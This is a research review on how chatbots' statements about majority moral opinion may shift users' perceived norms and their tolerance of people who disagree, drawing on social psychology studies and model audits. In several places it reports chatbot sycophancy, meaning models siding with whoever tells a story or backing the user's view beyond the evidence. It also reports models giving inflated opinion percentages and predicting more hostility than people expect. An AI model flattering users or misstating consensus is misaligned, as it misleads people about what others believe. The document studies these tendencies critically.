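# Chatbots, Perceived Moral Consensus and Tolerance of Dissent

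## Perceived norms, false consensus and tolerance

When people ask chatbots moral questions, the chatbots often answer by saying what other people think. For example, a user might ask whether it is wrong to cut off contact with an elderly parent, and the chatbot might reply that most people would say it is. This reply is a majority claim, a statement about how many people hold a view. Whether or not the claim is accurate, the user may come to think that disapproval is more common than they had supposed. If a cousin then mentions that she hasn't spoken to her father in three years, the user may judge her a little more quickly or stop returning her calls.

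A chatbot's effect on tolerance of dissent depends on three steps: what the chatbot answers, what the user then believes about other people's views, and how the user then treats those who disagree. The effect can fail at any step. A user may not believe the chatbot's claim about what most people think, may believe it and not care, or may think worse of someone who disagrees but treat them no differently. Even when the chatbot doesn't mention other people, the user may take a single confident answer for the common view. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, and much of the relevant psychology is decades older than chatbots.

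### What people believe about other people

A perceived norm is a person's belief, accurate or not, about what others in a group do or approve of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) argued in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* that researchers had got muddled results by failing to distinguish descriptive norms, which are what most people in a group do or think, from injunctive norms, which are what most of them approve or disapprove of. What most people do suggests what is sensible, whereas their approval or disapproval brings the prospect of social reward or punishment.

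What people commonly do usually matches what they approve of, but the two can differ. In one experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, 139 visitors to a hospital returned to their cars and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. Disapproval of littering is strong and widespread, yet 41 percent of the visitors dropped the handbill when the researchers had strewn the garage floor with rubbish, compared with 11 percent when they had cleaned it. The gap was widest, 54 percent compared with 6, when an accomplice had just dropped a handbill in front of the visitor. Cialdini and colleagues argue that a norm guides behaviour mainly when something brings it to mind. A majority claim almost always does this.

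In the case of the elderly parent, "most people think it is wrong" describes an injunctive norm, while "hardly anyone does it" describes a descriptive one. Either could be true without the other. The distinction blurs somewhat for moral opinions, because a statement about what most people condemn also describes what most people think. A second-order belief is a belief about other people's beliefs or choices. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to estimate a percentage, such as how many people out of a hundred would say an act is wrong.

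People often misjudge what others think and do. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers that measured 434 perceptions of other people's opinions, characteristics or behaviour. They counted an answer as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. Even by this fairly generous standard, only a fifth of the main beliefs they analysed were correct for more than half of respondents. People made larger errors about other groups than about their own, and their estimates of others' attitudes correlated positively with their own attitudes.

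Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group misjudge what most of the group privately thinks. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, traces the idea to the psychologists Floyd Allport and Daniel Katz. Katz surveyed American college students around 1930 and found that most white fraternity members privately had no objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to keep them out. These members wrongly believed that most of the others objected. If chatbots repeated a false claim about what most people think to enough users, they could in principle produce something similar, and an accurate claim could help to dispel it.

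### The sandwich-board experiment

People who hold a view tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it do. This difference is called the false consensus effect, and it is distinct from pluralistic ignorance, which concerns a group's average error. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) named the effect and gave its best-known demonstration.

An experimenter asked 80 Stanford undergraduates, who thought they were in a study of communication techniques, to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. The board read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still get their course credit. They marked their decision privately on a form and then estimated how many of their peers would agree to wear the board. Forty-eight students agreed and 32 refused. Averaged over the two signs, those who agreed estimated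 that 62.2 percent of their peers would also agree, while those who refused estimated 33.0 percent. This difference of about 29 percentage points is the false consensus effect. The gap was almost the same size among 104 other students who answered a hypothetical version of the request.

The word "false" is a little misleading, because the effect is defined relatively, as Ross and colleagues were careful to explain. A tightrope walker knows that few people walk tightropes, but will still think it less odd than the rest of us do. In their data for the "Eat at Joe's" board, 70 percent of the students agreed, but those who agreed underestimated that share, guessing 60.8 percent. The effect still appears because those who refused guessed lower, at 43.3 percent. The estimates of all 80 students average just under 50 percent, when 60 percent had in fact agreed, so the group as a whole also misjudged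 itself, which is what defines pluralistic ignorance. Miller makes the general point that the two can occur together. The samples are small, so the exact figures should not carry much weight.

The effect itself has held up well. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, describe a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests from 23 studies, which found an effect of moderate size. (Whether it is always an error is a separate statistical question, since one's own choice is some evidence about what others would choose.)

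Ross and colleagues offered several explanations for the false consensus effect. People mix with others like themselves, and their own choice comes to mind more easily than the alternative. They may also like to think of their choices as normal. For moral questions, the most important explanation seems to be that people fill in missing details. Someone who hears "cut off an elderly parent" and pictures a violent father will probably find estrangement defensible and assume that most people would agree. Someone who pictures a lonely and forgetful parent will assume the reverse. Both could be right about the case they have in mind. A chatbot's claim about what "most people" think leaves out the same details unless the chatbot specifies which parent it means and what the parent did.

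A user's estimate of what most people think therefore already leans towards the user's own view before they consult a chatbot. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to support the user's view or conduct more than the evidence warrants, would push the estimate further in that direction. A claim by the chatbot that most people disagree with the user would move it back, possibly closer to the truth.

Part of the experiment also bears on how people regard dissenters. After making their own choice, the students rated the personalities of two people described as earlier participants, one who had worn the board and one who had refused. The experimenters had invented both. Ross and colleagues added up how far each rating departed from "average" in either direction, so a high score means a confident judgment that the person is unusual. Refusers gave the wearer a score of 139.7 and their fellow refuser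 106.8. Wearers gave the two people similar scores, 120.1 and 125.3. Refusers, at least, read more into the character of someone who had chosen differently.

When the researchers adjusted for how common each student thought the behaviour was, the student's own choice no longer had a significant effect on these judgments. We would expect this if people infer character from behaviour because they think the behaviour is rare. If so, a chatbot that made estrangement seem rarer would also make the cousin seem more unusual. But the finding is a correlation, and the experimenters didn't tell anyone how many students had agreed. People can also consider someone unusual without thinking that person is bad.

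### Two reasons to follow a majority

People may go along with a majority because they think it is probably right, or because they want its approval. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard called the first informational influence, which is influence to accept what others say as evidence about reality, and the second normative influence, which is influence to meet others' expectations. Psychologists still use these terms. A person under normative influence alone may say things they do not believe.

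To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard borrowed a task from the psychologist Solomon Asch. Students had to say which of three lines matched a given line, and on 12 of every 18 trials three other participants gave the same, plainly wrong, answer. Over two rounds, each student had 24 chances to copy a wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with the others did so 7.08 times on average, and those who sat behind partitions and answered by pushing buttons did so 5.92 times. In a third version, students also sat behind partitions but were told that they belonged to a group competing for theatre tickets. The average rose to 12.47, even though the tickets were for the groups with the *fewest* errors and copying a wrong answer could only hurt. Nearly half of these students mentioned feeling an obligation to the group, while none of those behind partitions without a group did.

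Some pressure to fit in probably remained behind the partition, because many of Deutsch and Gerard's students had not grasped that the others could not identify them. Deutsch and Gerard did not treat the 5.92 errors made there as a measure of purely informational influence.

A private chat is more like Deutsch and Gerard's partitioned condition than their face-to-face one. No member of the supposed majority reads what the user types, and the user has no team to let down. A majority claim in a chat should therefore work mainly as information. Normative pressure may still play a part, since Deutsch and Gerard allowed that it can come from a single other party or from one's own expectations of oneself, and some users may want the chatbot's good opinion. Hearing that most people disapprove of estrangement also gives the user an idea of how relatives will react.

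The distinction affects how long any effect would last. People who conform for approval can stop when their audience leaves. Informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, a real change of opinion, according to the BCcampus textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*. A user who has taken a claim about what most people think as information would still believe it after the chat, when talking with the cousin.

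A user can take a chatbot's claim about what most people think as evidence of what others believe or as evidence of what is right, and the first does not entail the second. Someone with a strong moral conviction about estrangement may accept that most people disagree and conclude that they are mistaken. Deutsch and Gerard expected uncertain people to be the easiest to influence. In their experiment, students who first wrote their own answer on paper made fewer than three conformity errors on average, whether or not they sat face to face. People who bring a moral question to a chatbot may well be more like the students who had not written down an answer first.

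### What tolerance is, and what studies measure

Philosophers and psychologists use "tolerance" to mean putting up with something one disapproves of, whereas in everyday speech a tolerant person is often someone who doesn't mind. In the academic sense, there is nothing to tolerate in what one likes or doesn't care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* sets out three components: an objection (this is wrong), an acceptance (there are reasons to put up with it anyway), and a rejection, at the point where the reasons against putting up with it win. These create two boundaries, one between what a person agrees with and what they find wrong but tolerable, and one between the tolerable and the intolerable. A user who keeps inviting the cousin to dinner is therefore being tolerant only if they think what she did was wrong.

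Tolerance therefore differs from liking. Outgroup warmth, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate a group from 0 to 100, can be high where tolerance is low, and the reverse. *The social psychology of intergroup tolerance and intolerance* (Verkuyten et al., 2022) reports several large surveys that support this distinction. Among 3,712 people from the German and Dutch majority populations, about a third felt positively towards Muslims and supported their right to express their faith, but criticized what they saw as unequal treatment of women. In five Dutch samples, about 30 percent had neutral or positive feelings towards Muslims as a group but consistently disapproved of Muslim practices. A chatbot that made people like the other side more would therefore not necessarily make them more willing to put up with what the other side does.

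Tolerance here means willingness to accept, talk to and respect the rights of people whose views one rejects. Researchers measure it in several ways, and results on one measure may not match results on another. Some ask whether participants would avoid such a person, work with them or listen to them. Others ask about rights. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Verkuyten describes a common method. Participants first pick the group they like least from a list that includes, for example, feminists and right-wing activists. They then say whether this group should be free to protest in their neighbourhood or hand out leaflets at public buildings. Starting with a disliked group ensures that participants disapprove of the people they are asked about, which the definition of tolerance requires.

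Other studies ask participants to judge the dissenter's character, much as Ross and colleagues did. These judgments are the hardest to interpret, because thinking the cousin is selfish may be part of the objection, and someone who thinks so can still treat her decently. A harsher character rating is therefore at most a warning sign of intolerance. Questions about tolerance in general have a different weakness. Many people agree that others should be free to live as they like, but Verkuyten and colleagues point out that this agreement does not simply carry over to concrete cases such as abortion or religious clothing in public schools.

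### Claims about the issue and claims about dissenters

A chatbot could say in one reply that most people think it is wrong to cut off a parent and that most people think we should leave those who do it alone. The first is a majority claim about an issue, and the second is a majority claim about dissenters. Both could be true, but they could have opposite effects on how the user treats the cousin.

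The claim about the issue concerns the line between what is fine and what is wrong. If the user treats it as information, it strengthens the objection. It may also make the cousin seem more unusual, or make the question seem to have a single correct answer, so that she must be mistaken. The claim about dissenters concerns the line between what is tolerable and what is intolerable. It leaves the objection unchanged but gives the user a reason for restraint. Such reasons seem to matter. In a survey of 851 Dutch people by Verkuyten and colleagues, those who recognised arguments for allowing Muslim practices they disapproved of scored 3.23 on tolerance of these practices, against 2.61 for those who recognised none. The survey doesn't show which came first, since tolerant people may find such arguments easier to see.

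However, Verkuyten and colleagues do not count restraint as tolerance if it comes from fear of social disapproval. A user who leaves the cousin alone only because most people would frown on meddling is complying with a norm, while one who takes the majority's restraint as a sign that restraint is right comes closer to their definition of tolerance. Most questionnaires would not distinguish between these two users.

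The claims also may not cancel out when they appear together. In the study that Verkuyten describes for SPSP, researchers asked tolerant participants to reflect on public order and intolerant ones to reflect on freedom of speech. The tolerant participants became somewhat less tolerant of disruptive protests by their least-liked group, but the intolerant participants became more intolerant. Participants were thinking about values and had not been told what most people believe, so the result may not carry over to majority claims. If it does, a chatbot that adds "but most people would say it's her decision" may not undo the effect of the sentence before it.

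## What chatbots say about majority opinion and how accurate they are

A chatbot that answers the question about the elderly parent can convey other people's views in several ways. It can give a percentage, for example that 60 percent of Americans would call the estrangement wrong, which researchers can check against a survey. It can say that most people would call it wrong, which is less likely to be inaccurate because it is true whether the share is 51 percent or 95 percent. Or it can say only that the estrangement is wrong. That answer makes no claim about other people that could be inaccurate, but the user may still suppose, perhaps falsely, that most people agree.

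Nobody seems to have counted how often deployed chatbots do each of these. Researchers who audit models usually specify the form of the answer, so their results may not match what ordinary users see. Most of the models they audited also date from 2024 and 2025, and current chatbots may behave differently.

The closest thing to a count is *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026), which compared advice from four inexpensive models with highly voted comments on 11,565 posts to Reddit's relationship-advice forum. The human comments contained about five times as much language that urged or permitted action ("you can leave") as language that comforted ("that sounds really hard"), while the models used about four times as much comforting language as action language. On 153 posts where at least 70 percent of the comments leaned towards leaving the relationship, the models recommended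 leaving about half as often as people did.

Voting on that forum rewards blunt advice, so chatbots would probably differ less from ordinary friends. But if most chatbots answer like these four, users will often get no clear verdict unless they press for one. When people overwhelmingly agree on a question, a chatbot that hedges also makes it look more disputed than it is.

### Verdicts on divided questions

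When researchers do ask for verdicts, the models' answers are much less divided than people's. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. One poster, who had two children and could afford to pay for a brother's graduate school, wondered whether it was all right to refuse. Models tend to side with whoever tells the story, even against the forum's verdict, and may have memorised posts in training. The researchers therefore had a model rewrite each post in neutral terms, and they dropped any that still resembled forum posts. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 for each.

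Russo and colleagues then put each dilemma to ten models, as many times as there were human judgments on it. They scored each model by the gap between the share of people who called the conduct acceptable and the share of the model's answers that did, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete opposition. The gap averaged 0.25 for the best GPT models, 0.28 for the Claude models and 0.22 for a pool of several models. It was small where at least nine in ten people agreed, but on the most evenly divided dilemmas it rose to about 0.30 for the pool and 0.34 for the GPT models.

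To see what a gap of this size means, suppose that 55 of 100 people find it acceptable to refuse the brother and 45 do not. A model that calls the refusal acceptable 90 times out of 100 has a gap of 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. It favours the majority's side, so a test that looked only at the majority verdict would mark it correct. Yet if 100 users asked, 90 would hear the view of the 55 and only ten would hear the view of the 45. If the chatbot told a user that 90 percent of people agreed, it would be making a false statement. When it gives 90 users the same verdict, each answer may be perfectly defensible, but together they make the minority view look rare. (A model that called the refusal acceptable only 20 times out of 100 would also score 0.35, and it would favour the minority.)

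Part of this pattern follows from how the score is calculated. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would score 0.05 on a question that split people 95 to 5, and 0.45 on one that split them 55 to 45. Any adviser who answers consistently will score worse where people divide, however wise the advice, so the score doesn't show that models misunderstand divided questions. But it does show that a user can't tell from one verdict, or from asking the same chatbot ten times, whether nearly everyone agrees or barely half do.

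Models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6 percent of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for people's top ten. This could matter for tolerance, because in the Dutch survey people who recognised arguments for practices they disapproved of were more tolerant of those practices. Prompting can reduce this narrowness. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with values that people tend to raise on the same topic, the average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08.

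Much the same happens with advice in ordinary prose. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action, and told them to choose one. Ten people had also chosen between the two. Where people split about evenly, a model asked repeatedly gave the same recommendation more than 90 percent of the time on average. Ten models from different families still agreed with each other at least 83 percent of the time, so a user who asks a second chatbot will often get the same advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues worry that giving millions of people consistent advice on a divided question pushes them all the same way, though they do not think a chatbot should give advice in proportion to public opinion.

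Models also sometimes contradict a clear majority. Even some of the strongest models recommended the less popular action in 15 to 20 percent of the cases where at least 80 percent of people agreed. In one dilemma, a manager who fears layoffs as much as the team does asks whether to admit it. Nine of ten people said to hide the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it. A user who assumed most people agreed with that answer would be wrong. These dilemmas concern empathy, assertiveness and similar traits more than right and wrong, so the rate may differ for moral questions.

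### Good averages and poor spreads

Models estimate the average opinion very accurately when researchers ask them for it directly. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 555 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans had rated how appropriate 50 of these were, on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were off by 0.68 points on average, and no participant's own ratings came as close. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer than at least 96 percent of the participants.

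The comparison favours the models because participants gave their own ratings rather than predicting the average. Strimling and colleagues counted any distance from the mean as error, assuming that people who rate appropriateness are reporting what they believe the shared norm is. Someone who sees nothing wrong with crying on a bus but knows that others disapprove would score badly. The behaviours are also matters of manners, on which people probably agree more than they do about estranged parents.

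Still, the models were clearly accurate about most of these norms, and there is similar evidence for moral verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each matched the majority of human annotators 88 to 89 percent of the time across five areas of ethics, although they often chose different principles to justify the same verdict.

A model can accurately predict a group's average rating of an act and still be wrong about how much its members disagree. Suppose half of a group rates an act 0 and the other half rates it 9. The average is 4.5, and the group is sharply divided. In a second group, half rate the act 4 and half rate it 5, so the average is the same even though people hardly disagree. By Strimling and colleagues' measure, a model that predicts 4.5 is exactly right about both groups.

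The way a question is asked can also hide disagreement. If a model always gives the more likely of two answers, a 55 to 45 split becomes 100 to 0, even if the model could have stated the split correctly. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini and 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 American adults. In one version, they asked the model twenty times to answer as a member of a group, such as conservative white women. In the other, they asked it once for the percentage of the group that would choose each answer.

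The stated percentages had almost the right spread. Their standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, was on average 0.042 higher than the human one. The repeated single answers varied far too little, with a standard deviation 0.423 below the human one. The percentages were also usually closer to the true average. If this holds for moral questions, a user who wants to know how divided people are would learn much more by asking the chatbot for a percentage than by repeatedly asking for its verdict.

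However, stated percentages can be badly wrong. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, analysed a public set of near-daily model predictions from the 2024 American presidential campaign of what share of voters would view each candidate favourably. All nine model versions that gave usable figures for Kamala Harris overestimated her favourability. The median was around 60 percent, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and two versions went above 80. Internet access didn't reliably help, even though pollsters were publishing favourability figures every few weeks. A few models refused to give figures. Most moral questions have been polled far less, so a confident percentage about estrangement may have little evidence behind it.

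### Do models show a false consensus effect?

When people estimate what others think, they lean towards their own choice. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tested four models for the same tendency, using short stories from a 1977 paper by Ross and colleagues. In one story, a student must choose whether to write a course paper alone or in a group.

The original test didn't work on the models because they nearly always made the same choice. GPT-4 chose to write alone 40 times out of 40, so there were no runs with the other choice to compare. Choi and colleagues therefore assigned the choices. They told each model that it was a student who had picked one option, asked what percentage of people would agree, and then repeated this with the other option. The table shows how many percentage points higher a model's estimate for an option was when it was told it had chosen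 that option.

| Story | Students in 1977 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a paper alone or in a group | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Sign or refuse a release in a supermarket | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Pay or contest a traffic fine | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Vote for or against space research | 17.2 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that models show the effect, since each did so in three of the four stories. The table supports a weaker claim, because the gap was smaller than the students' in 12 of 16 cases and varied widely from story to story. One of the statistically significant gaps was a single point, which reached significance only because the researchers had turned off randomness, so the answers barely varied.

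Their second experiment may matter more for chatbot users. Before asking for the estimate, the researchers added an argument for or against the choice the model had supposedly made. In the supermarket story, an argument against the choice turned GPT-4's gap from 8.3 to −9.5 and Claude 3's from 25.5 to −29.5, so the estimates moved with the argument rather than the choice. Similarly, a user who explains at length why they had to cut off a parent might hear that more people would agree with them. But an irrelevant passage raised GPT-4's gap about as much as a supporting argument did, so the estimates may just be unstable.

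These models are now old, and newer tests do not settle the question. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found that a model underestimated how many others would share its preference by 3.8 to 18.5 points. The "others" were repeated answers from the same model, which are far more uniform than those of any group of people. An estimate of 65 percent may be sensible for a group of people but look too low when compared with the model's nearly unanimous answers. Bose therefore treats the result as an artefact. The test also compares estimates with an actual share, whereas Ross and colleagues compared the estimates of people who had chosen differently.

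*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports a simulation with newer models that produced something closer to pluralistic ignorance. Eighty percent of the AI agents in each group privately opposed a policy, but many went along with it in discussion. When the dissenting agents were asked afterwards how many shared their private opposition, their average guess was 66 percent with GPT-4o-mini, 49 percent with GPT-4o and 42 percent with Kimi-K2.7. They had apparently mistaken the others' public statements for their private views, as the fraternity members in Katz's survey did. The agents' instructions set up the conflict, so this is only weak evidence about ordinary chats.

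### Claims about what people would do

A chatbot can also make claims about how most people would treat a dissenter, and models tend to predict too much hostility. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people how family and close friends, acquaintances and strangers would and should react to 450 everyday violations of norms, such as taking credit for a colleague's work. Participants expected strangers to do nothing about 60 percent of the time. They expected even family and close friends to do nothing in 22 percent of cases and to confront the person in 35 percent.

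Six models, among them GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, predicted punishment in many cases where people expected none. They were especially prone to predict gossip and verbal confrontation, although the commercial models did shift towards inaction for strangers. The contrast grew when the question was what observers *should* do. Models then moved from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. (Some chatbots likewise portray partisans as more extreme than they are.)

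A user who asks how the family will react to the cousin's estrangement may therefore be told that most relatives would confront her, when only a minority would. This might harm tolerance more than overstating disapproval would, because it suggests that confronting her is normal. Each scenario had only a few human raters (at least three), so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

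### Whose majority?

The meaning of "most people" depends on which people are counted. A majority of Americans could accept estrangement from a parent while a majority in the user's own country, generation or congregation condemns it. The audits also compared models with particular groups. Russo and colleagues used an English-speaking Reddit forum, and Strimling and colleagues used Americans who take online surveys. On the relationship-advice forum, where voters favour leaving, the majority may well be kinder to the cousin than her own relatives are. A model could match the majority in any of these groups and still be wrong about the people the user has in mind.

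Models can adjust their answers to a country to some extent. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) covers 125 countries. Given only a country's name, Claude and Llama predicted survey results with an average error of about 7 to 8 percentage points. But they were predicting people's beliefs about their compatriots' willingness to pay for climate action, and such beliefs can be far from the truth. A chatbot that presented these beliefs as the majority's actual opinion would pass on a common mistake. National figures can also hide large differences within a country.

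Other results suggest that naming a group changes a model's answer without necessarily making it more accurate. In the space research story, Claude 3's false consensus gap was 1.0 point when Choi and colleagues told it that it was a Korean student, and 17.3 points when they told it that it was an American student. Russo and colleagues gave models an age and gender drawn from those that forum users reported, but this did no better than asking the GPT models without those details. Gong and colleagues cite earlier research in which models represented minority groups less accurately and leaned by default towards the views of educated, well-off people. Taubenfeld and colleagues say their dataset could help to answer questions about language.

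When a chatbot refers to "most people" without naming a group, it may be reflecting the views of the people who wrote its training text. On family estrangement, those writers probably include many people who have cut off a parent and many parents whose children have cut them off. People without strong feelings about estrangement have little reason to write about it. The chatbot's answer might therefore be a fair summary of what has been written on the subject but a poor guide to public opinion.

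### Differences between models

Chatbots agree with one another more on some questions than on others. The models that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested mostly recommended the same actions, and Strimling and colleagues found that models tended to err in the same direction. For instance, GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both rated reading in church far less appropriate than people did, probably because people had hymns and prayers in mind. But when four models sorted the relationship posts into 70 types of problem, all four agreed on only 17.8 percent, though some disagreement is unsurprising with so many labels. Van Nuenen describes a woman with severe anxiety about large groups whose boyfriend insisted that she spend every weekend with his family. One model classed this as a violation of her boundaries and the other three chose neutral labels, so they differed on whether anybody had done anything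 wrong.

Models also disagree about how to treat people with a bad reputation. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) showed 21 models short descriptions of one person helping, or refusing to help, another. Each description came with the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient, either good or bad, and the model rated the person who helped or refused. When that opinion was good, nearly all the models approved of helping and disapproved of refusing.

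When the recipient was bad, most models still approved of helping but differed over refusing, which newer versions tended to excuse. Llama 3.3 70B reversed the usual rule, approving of people who refused and disapproving of those who helped. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B tended to condemn anyone who dealt with a bad person, whether they helped or refused. Even two Claude models, 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet, applied quite different norms. So if a chatbot has already judged the cousin harshly, whether it approves of a user who still lends her money may depend on the model.

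## Experiments that tell people what others think

Psychologists have studied for years how people learn others' views from courts, polls and online crowds. Their results suggest what effect a chatbot might have, although a chatbot differs from each of these sources.

*Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change* (Tankard and Paluck, 2016) describes three sources of people's ideas about a norm: the behaviour of individuals, summary information about a group, and signals from institutions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* gives an example of each: a friend says he approves of same-sex marriage, a study finds that 62 percent of Americans support it, and the Supreme Court rules in its favour.

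For estrangement from a parent, the equivalents might be a cousin who no longer visits her father, a poll on the subject, and a law that obliged adult children to support their parents. Unlike the other two, the law doesn't report anybody's opinion, but people may still infer opinion from it. Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) explains that people see trusted institutions as representing society, so they may read a decision as a sign of what the public thinks and how its views are changing.

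### The ruling on same-sex marriage

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled, in Obergefell v. Hodges, that same-sex couples had a right to marry. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, ran a controlled experiment before the ruling and a series of surveys before and after it.

Researchers recruited more than 1,600 people for an experiment, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some participants read that a panel of experts thought a ruling in favour of same-sex marriage was very likely, and others read that the panel thought it was very unlikely. The researchers had made up both opinions. Participants who read that a favourable ruling was likely thought other Americans were more supportive. They also expressed more favourable attitudes of their own towards both gay marriage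 and gay people.

Participants were randomly assigned an article to read, so the articles must have caused the difference. But we can't tell from the comparison whether one article raised support or the other lowered it. Participants may also have reasoned that experts would expect a favourable ruling only if public opinion had already shifted in favour. In that case, they were responding as much to a hint about public opinion as to the Court.

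For the surveys, Tankard and Paluck questioned another 1,063 people five times between March and late July 2015. Right after the real ruling, people's estimates of how many Americans supported same-sex marriage rose, but their own opinions did not change. Separate data from different people before and after the ruling showed the same pattern, so repeated questioning probably did not cause it.

*The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, a 2022 Behavioral Scientist article by members of the research team, adds that the pattern held for both liberals and conservatives. It also reports that perceived support jumped by twice as much as Americans' own support had grown over the previous 15 years. That is hard to believe if it means percentage points, because their own support had grown a great deal in that time. The direction of the change is therefore more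 reliable than its size.

Attitudes moved in the experiment but not after the real ruling. Tankard told the Association for Psychological Science that people's opinions are tied to other views they hold, such as religious ones, which keep those opinions from changing. This explains the survey results but not why attitudes moved in the experiment. The difference may arise because the experiment compared two opposite messages, whereas the real ruling gave everyone the same message, and many people had probably expected it. Reading an article may also shift people's answers slightly, and only for a few minutes.

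The surveys also ended about four weeks after the ruling, so they can't show whether attitudes later followed the change in norms. Research over longer periods suggests that they do. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study in which anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had passed their own laws. Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016) summarises surveys from before and after marriage equality, which found greater approval of gay men and lesbians, or at least less opposition. States weren't assigned these laws at random, so attitudes might have improved anyway. Still, if a chatbot changed what users believed about others, we couldn't assume that their own views would stay the same for years.

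The surveys can't separate the effect of the ruling from that of the celebrations around it. Americans heard about the ruling at the same time as they saw wedding photographs, parades and the White House lit up in rainbow colours, so perceived support may have risen because of either. If the celebrations caused the rise, the finding may not apply to chatbots, whose answers come without such public displays.

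Eisner, Turner-Zwinkels and Spini (2021), in *The Impact of Laws on Norms Perceptions*, first surveyed 830 residents of the canton of Vaud, who overestimated how much other residents disapproved of same-sex parenting and marriage. Switzerland then introduced a law that let people adopt a same-sex partner's child. In a second study, Eisner and colleagues told some of the 437 participants about the new law. They perceived less societal disapproval of same-sex parenting than participants who weren't told.

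Learning about the law from a questionnaire was enough to change the norm people perceived, but it did not affect the pluralistic ignorance that Eisner and colleagues measured. A chatbot could likewise move a user's estimate in the right direction and still leave it well short of the truth.

Tankard and Paluck measured attitudes towards gay people, which are closer to outgroup warmth than to tolerance of dissent. The dissenters were the Americans who still opposed same-sex marriage, and who now seemed to be a smaller minority. The surveys did not show whether anyone became less tolerant of them.

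### The abortion ruling

On 24 June 2022 the Supreme Court decided Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization, which overturned Roe v. Wade and ended the constitutional right to abortion. Most Americans supported legal access to abortion, and after the ruling people concluded that this support was stronger than they had thought. If they had simply taken the ruling as a sign of public opinion, they would have concluded that support was weaker.

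*Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* (Clark, Paluck and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys of Americans in April 2022, in May after the draft decision leaked to the press, and three days after the final ruling. The researchers followed one group throughout and also recruited about 5,000 new people for each of the last two surveys. Between May and June, respondents' estimates of how far "people in America" supported legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points in the group they followed and by 2.0 points in the new samples. The change is small, but Americans' own support had grown by only about 6 points in the previous decade.

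Respondents' own attitudes hardly changed. Personal support for legal abortion rose by 2.6 points in the new samples but not in the group that Clark and colleagues followed, and moral opposition did not change in either.

The Court did influence people on narrower matters. The disputed Mississippi law banned abortion after 15 weeks, and after the ruling the average age at which respondents considered a fetus viable fell from just above 15 weeks to just below. After the leak, the share who thought the Court should overturn Roe rose by 3.0 points in the group followed over time and 6.4 points in the new samples, mainly among Republicans. People apparently treated the Court as an authority on the law but not as a guide to what other Americans thought.

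Clark and colleagues attribute the shift in perceived norms to what people saw and heard after the decision. Of 21 polls on abortion from around that time, 20 found strong public support for abortion rights. News coverage cited only those 20, and the other poll appeared only on a small network of right-wing websites. Immediately after the ruling, people posted some four million tweets engaging with polls that showed majority support. Anyone who followed the news would have learned that the Court and the public disagreed.

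This explanation fits a more general argument in *Engineering social change using social norms* (Prentice and Paluck, 2020), which describes norms as hypotheses that people keep testing against what they observe. A hotel guest who reads that most guests reuse their towels may see piles of used ones on the housekeeping cart and doubt the claim. What people saw around them matched the Court's ruling in Obergefell but not in Dobbs, and after Dobbs they seem to have relied on what they saw instead of the ruling.

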